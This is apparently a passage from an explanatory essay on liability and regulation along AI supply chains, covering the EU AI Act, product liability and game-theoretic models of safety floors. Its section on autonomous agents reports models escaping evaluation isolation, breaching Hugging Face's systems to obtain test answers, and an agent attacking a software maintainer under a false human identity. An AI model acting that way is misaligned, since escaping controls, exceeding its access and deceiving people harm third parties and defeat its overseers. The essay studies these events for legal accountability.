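These positions can change after the sale. *Article 25*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, lists three ways for a deployer or other party to become the provider of a high-risk system. It can put its own name on the system, although a contract may allocate the duties differently. It can modify the system substantially, as the hospital might by retraining a tool made for adults so that it can assess children. Or it can give a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one.

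*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) applies this last rule to a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system and uses it to build a tool for ranking job applicants. The company becomes the provider because it changed the system's purpose, even if it never altered the model. A contractor that turned a chat system into a triage tool would also become the provider.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it still has to cooperate. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act, specifies that the original provider must supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider targeted access for testing. In the example of the misread abbreviations, the AI company could not lawfully have withheld its test results. But an original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying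 that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

A separate paragraph covers suppliers whose models, tools or services go into a high-risk system. These suppliers must agree in writing with the provider on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. This paragraph does not contain the opt-out for companies that forbid high-risk use, though such a company is unlikely to sign an agreement of this kind. The AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms, which would help a small contractor negotiating with a much larger supplier.

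Fine-tuning can also make the contractor the provider of a general-purpose model. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest that this happens when the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. Fine-tuning on a single hospital's records would use far less.

Article 25 works best when one identifiable party makes one identifiable change. Schnurr describes a hospital that uses four systems from different vendors. The first estimates the risk of surgery and passes its score to others that advise on anaesthesia and monitor patients for deterioration afterwards. The first vendor recalibrates its model on newer patients, following a plan it had declared in advance. The update makes the model more accurate and probably does not count as a substantial modification. But the later systems, though unchanged, now receive scores with a different meaning and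 may miss patients who are getting worse. Nobody becomes a new provider, because no single system has changed enough.

It is also unclear whether an organisation gives a general-purpose assistant a high-risk purpose through ordinary office use. For example, a nurse might ask a hospital's assistant to summarise the notes of everyone in the waiting room, and then decide whom to see first. In June 2026, according to Schnurr, the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the value chain.

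None of this binds the hospital's suppliers yet. According to the law firm Cooley, the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the high-risk rules were due to apply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in regulated products. A triage tool that counts as a medical device may fall under the later date. Until the rules apply, the hospital has to obtain the same cooperation through its contracts.

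### Compensation for the patient

The AI Act lets authorities fine companies, but a patient who wants compensation needs liability law. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for injury from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, as can a firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control.

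If the contractor and the AI company are both liable for the same injury, the patient can claim the full amount from either. The one that pays may then seek a contribution from the other under national law. This comes close to giving the patient a single defendant to find while still sharing responsibility between the two. The AI company also can't escape the patient's claim by pointing to its contract with the contractor.

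The patient still has to show that the product was defective, and one wrong score may not be enough. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect when the patient has shown that one is likely and the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers products, not medical care, so a claim that the hospital's staff relied on the tool carelessly would normally fall under national negligence law.

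### When an agent acts on its own

An AI agent pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out its own steps. Reed and colleagues distinguish goal autonomy, which the human user keeps, from solution autonomy, which the agent has. The user could be held responsible for the agent, as people already are for their employees and the machines they use, but Reed and colleagues point out that this responsibility usually depends on whether the user could have foreseen the risk and what precautions the user took. The less predictable the agent is, the harder it is to show that anyone should have foreseen what it did.

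California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, may test this. It concerns a cyberattack in July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in August that experimental models had bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet during a cybersecurity evaluation, and had compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face concluded that the models were trying to obtain the answers to a cybersecurity test, and said that they had accessed five customer datasets.

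The rest of the state's case is allegation. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI deliberately tested the models without the protections it gives its public products. In the weeks before the attack, it allegedly missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and it allegedly learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. The complaint states that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It rejects talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. It wants court orders to change the company's conduct, the surrender of any profits from that conduct, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

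*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) includes OpenAI's reply. Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson, said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. Pusateri added that the company had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Pusateri did not argue in this reply that the agents, rather than OpenAI, were responsible.

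California law would probably not allow that argument in an ordinary claim for damages. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It puts into law a point that Nissenbaum made thirty years earlier, when she compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting.

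The section may not govern this suit directly, because it covers harm to the plaintiff, and here the plaintiff is the state, while the agents broke into Hugging Face. Under the section, a defendant can still dispute causation or foreseeability and, according to the policy database AGORA, present evidence of other parties' fault. The complaint's claim about foreseeability is therefore very important. A court might ask whether OpenAI could have foreseen this particular attack, or only whether it could have foreseen that agents with such skills might escape a weak test environment. The state's case is much easier if the court asks the second question.

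The suit is simple in one respect, because OpenAI built the models, ran the agents and controlled the test. If a hospital's agent cancelled the wrong appointments, section 1714.46 would stop the AI company, the contractor and the hospital from blaming the agent, but they could still blame one another.

Sometimes nobody can find the operator. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, in which an agent attacked the maintainer of a software project who had rejected its proposed code. The agent used an invented human identity, and nobody could identify its operator. Nguyen and colleagues had used earlier research and 27 interviews with AI professionals to list 20 conditions that make accountability unachievable, and they found 17 of them in this case. They argue that in such circumstances no amount of effort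 will produce an accountable party unless the arrangement itself changes. Their evidence is one case, assessed with their own checklist, but it shows a limit of California's rule, which can remove a defendant's excuse only if somebody can identify the defendant.

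## Does it matter which principal the rules bind?

Even when every party in a supply chain can be identified, a rule for one of them can change how the others behave. If the law holds the contractor responsible for the triage tool's safety, the AI company may spend less on making its base model safe. Chandrasekaran and colleagues treat governance as a game because the principals want different things and each one's best choice depends on what the others do. For example, an owner who wants a model to withstand adversarial inputs may train it to give very stable answers near the cases in its training data. That stability can make it easier for an attacker to find out whose records were used.

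### The commission game

In a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game, the leader moves first and the follower sees that move before responding. The leader can therefore predict the follower's best reply to each possible move and choose the move with the most favourable reply. The players' interests can differ without being exact opposites. A regulator acts as a leader when it publishes a limit and a scale of fines.

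Chandrasekaran and colleagues illustrate the idea with a hypothetical commission. The regulator first sets limits on privacy and fairness. The differential privacy budget $\varepsilon$ must be below 10 (lower means stronger privacy), and the rate at which the model gives a particular answer, such as "urgent", may differ by at most 10% between groups.

The owner then chooses its own specifications and commissions two competing builders. Each builder picks a design and data sources, and decides how to divide the privacy budget among the steps of the life cycle. Neither builder sees the other's choices, so they play a simultaneous game inside the larger sequential one. The owner accepts one of the two models, and the regulator audits it. The regulator can fine the owner in proportion to how far the model exceeds the limits, or offer a tax break for a model that is certifiably fairer. The game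 may repeat, and the regulator can revise its limits between rounds.

The fines and rewards go to the owner, although the builders make most of the technical decisions. A builder has a reason to respect the limits only if the owner would reject a model that breaks them. A hospital that cannot measure $\varepsilon$ might pick the more accurate of two models and then pay a fine for the builder's choice. Chandrasekaran and colleagues left most of the payoffs unspecified and did not solve the game, so we can't tell from their paper how often this would happen.

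### One builder and two regulators

Yaghini, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, simplified the problem enough to simulate it. Their game, SpecGame, has no separate owner, so the builder pays its own fines. It faces a privacy regulator, who sets a limit $\varepsilon$, and a fairness regulator, who sets a limit $\gamma$ on the gap between groups. The builder chooses the model with the lowest loss:

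$$\ell_{\text{build}} = \text{error} + \lambda_{\text{priv}} C_{\text{priv}} \max(0, \hat{\varepsilon} - \varepsilon) + \lambda_{\text{fair}} C_{\text{fair}} \max(0, \hat{\gamma} - \gamma)$$

Here $\hat{\varepsilon}$ and $\hat{\gamma}$ are the values the regulators measure in the finished model, and each $C$ is a penalty rate a regulator chooses. The scales $\lambda$, which only the builder knows, convert penalties into units of error. For two datasets of face photographs, Yaghini and colleagues estimated scales of 0.01 for privacy and 0.3 for fairness.

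Suppose that exceeding the privacy limit by 4 would reduce the builder's error by 0.05, or five percentage points. At a penalty rate of 1, the penalty is $0.01 \times 1 \times 4 = 0.04$. This is smaller than the reduction in error, so the builder breaks the limit and accepts the penalty. At a rate of 2, the penalty is 0.08, and the builder is better off complying.

To simulate the game, Yaghini and colleagues first trained many models to map the best available combinations of accuracy, privacy and fairness. In each round, the players moved along this map in whichever direction reduced their own losses. The researchers then trained a new model at the chosen point and updated the map. In four games, the regulators announced limits but no penalties. The builder met the limits at the start, then adjusted the model to improve its accuracy, and all four games ended with the privacy or fairness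 limit violated.

The order of moves also mattered. In a gender-classification task, Yaghini and colleagues compared games in which the builder moved first with games in which the regulators did. When the builder led, its models, which could decline to answer, were about 5 percentage points more accurate on average and answered about 5 percentage points more of the queries. The gap between groups grew by only 0.02, but $\varepsilon$ rose by 4, which loosens the privacy guarantee by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55. They conclude that regulators should announce their requirements before builders settle on a design.

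Higher penalties do not always help. In one series of games, both penalty rates started at 1, and many games ended about 6% over the fairness limit. Raising both rates to 3 removed the fairness violations but led to larger privacy violations, and the privacy regulator had to raise its rate to 4.5 to eliminate the remaining privacy violations. In other runs, combining a very high privacy rate with a low fairness rate produced slightly weaker privacy. Two regulators who set their fines separately could therefore partly undo each other's work, even when they regulate only one company.

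### A developer and a specialist

SpecGame doesn't show what happens when a second company adapts the first one's model. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study a general-purpose developer, G, and a specialist, D, who adapts G's model for a particular use. In the hospital example, G is the AI company and D is the contractor.

The regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for G, D or both. G and D agree how to share the revenue. G then builds the model to safety level $\beta_0$, and D raises it to $\beta_1$. In the simplest version, their payoffs are

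$$U_G = \delta r \beta_1 - c_0 \beta_0^2 \qquad\qquad U_D = (1-\delta) r \beta_1 - c_1 (\beta_1 - \beta_0)^2$$

where $r$ is the revenue from each unit of final safety, $\delta$ is G's share of it, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ determine how fast costs rise. Either company can withdraw, which leaves both with nothing.

Regulation backfires if final safety is lower than it would have been without any rules. A floor on D alone backfires when it is below the safety level the companies would have reached anyway and G earns more by letting D do just enough to comply than it would earn without regulation. Laufer and colleagues proved that, with costs of this form, some floor on D backfires whenever both companies get a share of the revenue.

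Suppose $r = 1$, each company gets half the revenue, and both cost coefficients are 0.5. The figures in this table are computed from the paper's formulas, and Laufer and colleagues do not report them.

| Floors | Safety G builds | Final safety | G's payoff | D's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 on D | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.045 |
| 1.2 on D | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.59 | 0 |
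| 0.6 on G | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.37 | 0.425 |
| 0.6 on G and 1.2 on D | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Without regulation, D adds 0.5 to whatever safety level it receives, because adding more would cost D more than it brought in. G builds 0.5 itself, which raises final safety to 1.0 and earns G 0.375. If G built nothing, final safety would be only 0.5 and G would earn 0.25. But if D must meet a floor of 0.9, G can build nothing and rely on D to reach it, since D would still rather earn 0.045 than withdraw. Final safety then falls to 0.9, and G's payoff rises to 0.45.

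Any floor on D between 0.75 and 1.0 backfires in this example, and the lowest of these floors do the most damage. The range depends on how the companies share the revenue. It starts at 0.9 if G gets 20% of the revenue and at about 0.61 if G gets 80%. Rules that bind only the specialist are therefore riskier when the general-purpose developer takes most of the revenue.

A strict floor on D does raise safety, but when the floor is 1.2, G builds just enough to stop D from withdrawing and takes all the profit. A floor of 0.6 on G alone raises safety to 1.1 but leaves G slightly worse off than before. With both floors, safety reaches 1.2 and each company earns 0.42, more than either earned without regulation.

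The companies could not reach this result with a promise alone. Once G had built 0.6, D could stop at 1.1 and earn 0.425 instead of 0.42. G would then earn 0.37, less than the 0.375 it gets with no agreement, so it would not build 0.6 in the first place. The two floors make the promise binding. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) applies the same kind of game to rules on how openly G must release its model, and also identifies rules that benefit both companies.

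The case for binding both parties agrees with an older idea from the economics of accident law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), citing the economist Steven Shavell's work, argues that when several parties can each reduce a harm, a rule that exempts one of them from liability encourages that party to underinvest in prevention.

A regulator would still struggle to apply the backfiring result. In an essay for Fast Company Middle East, Laufer and colleagues define a weak floor as one at or below the level the companies would have reached without regulation. Nobody can observe that level once a rule is in force, so a regulator would have to estimate it from the companies' costs, revenue and private contracts. In the worked example, an error of 0.1 could turn a harmless floor into one that reduces safety.

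### When specialists compete

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one general-purpose provider that serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use its model for customer service. Accidents cost the firms money, and both they and the provider can pay for more safety training. In this model, a minimum standard never reduces safety, whether it applies to the provider or to the firms.

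Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier paper's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. How firms respond when the provider does less seems especially important. In Tsoy's model, each firm aims for a fixed total amount of safety training and makes up whatever the provider leaves out. If the target is 10 units and the provider's work is worth 4, the firm adds 6, and if the provider's work is worth only 1, the firm adds 9. A floor of 8 changes nothing, because the firm would reach 10 anyway. In Laufer and colleagues' model, D adds the same amount however little G does, so only a floor can make D fill the gap.

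The timing of the bargain also differs. Tsoy's provider invests before negotiating its fee, so it gets less for a less safe model. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the companies agree on their shares before G builds anything, and G keeps its share even if it neglects safety. Whether a rule for the contractor would backfire may therefore depend on whether the contractor can still renegotiate or switch suppliers after seeing how safe the base model is.

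In Tsoy's model, the upstream provider may invest less in safety than would be best for the industry as a whole, because its safety work benefits every firm but its fees recover only part of that benefit. A subsidy or a moderate standard for the provider could correct this. A very strict standard could drive the provider out of the market, and one imposed on the firms could lead them to stop using the provider's model.

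The effect of a policy can also change as technology gets cheaper. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) studies consumers' gains, not safety, in a market with one provider and two competing firms. Policies that push the firms to compete on price help consumers only when computing or data preparation is expensive. When these are cheap, lower prices can leave consumers worse off because they weaken the firms' incentive to improve their models by fine-tuning. Computing subsidies, by contrast, help only when these costs are low.

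### How far the models apply

Laufer and colleagues represent safety as one number that D can raise but never lower. This is a strong assumption, since Hopkins and colleagues showed that a downstream firm can undo fairness that an upstream firm trained into a model. A single number also can't show whether a triage tool has become safer if it gets better at spotting heart attacks but worse at treating two groups of patients alike.

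What an auditor measures can change what a developer works on. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026) models an auditor who commits to a plan for checking several statistics and a developer who redirects its efforts in response. The developer's response can make the audit more or less effective at revealing harm. The paper proves that, in a simple case with two symmetrical statistics, the response always makes the audit less effective.

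The backfiring model and Tsoy's both assume that companies comply with the rules. In the worked example, the floor of 0.9 gives D a strong reason to cheat, because D earns 0.045 if it complies but would earn 0.125 if it secretly stopped at 0.5. If G still cut its own work to zero, final safety would be half of what it was without regulation, although G probably wouldn't do so if it expected D to cheat.

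Imperfect audits also weaken SpecGame's penalties. If an audit catches a violation only one time in three, the expected penalty for exceeding $\varepsilon$ by 4 at a penalty rate of 2 falls from 0.08 to about 0.027, well below the 0.05 gain in accuracy. The regulator would need a rate above 3.75 to deter the builder. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) includes this uncertainty in a game about machine unlearning. An auditor decides how intensively to inspect while a company decides how thoroughly to remove people's data, and neither sees the other's choice. More inspection makes detection more likely but costs the auditor more.

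The people with the most to lose usually cannot act in these games. The patients whose records trained the model cannot withdraw them, and a patient whom the tool underrates cannot sue. Harm to such people affects the companies only if it reduces revenue or leads to a penalty. In Laufer and colleagues' model, revenue rises with safety. This is plausible when buyers can judge safety and suffer if they misjudge it, but less plausible when the harm falls on a neighbouring clinic that never bought the tool.

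Some models do give users a choice. In the game in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), users can refuse to adopt AI, and developers and regulators then get no benefit from it. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models repeated dealings between users and companies and finds that companies can shift more and more risk onto users unless checking on the companies takes few resources. A hospital could make such checks, but an emergency patient could hardly do so before being assessed.

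All these results come from mathematics or simulation. SpecGame's simulations used small image classifiers that identified gender or smiles in photographs of faces, or recognized handwritten digits. Yaghini and colleagues warn that penalties that suit one task may not suit another, even within image recognition. Laufer and colleagues say that their model does not assess any existing law or show whether liability, audits or taxes would work best. Their game also has only two layers, while the chains that Cen and colleagues mapped can run through several intermediaries.

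The AI Act is hard to place in the backfiring model for similar reasons. Its main duties resemble a floor on D, since they fall on the provider of a high-risk system, who is often the specialist. But the suppliers' duty to cooperate could help D discover that G had neglected safety. The model has no term for such information, so it cannot show whether sharing it would be enough to prevent backfiring.
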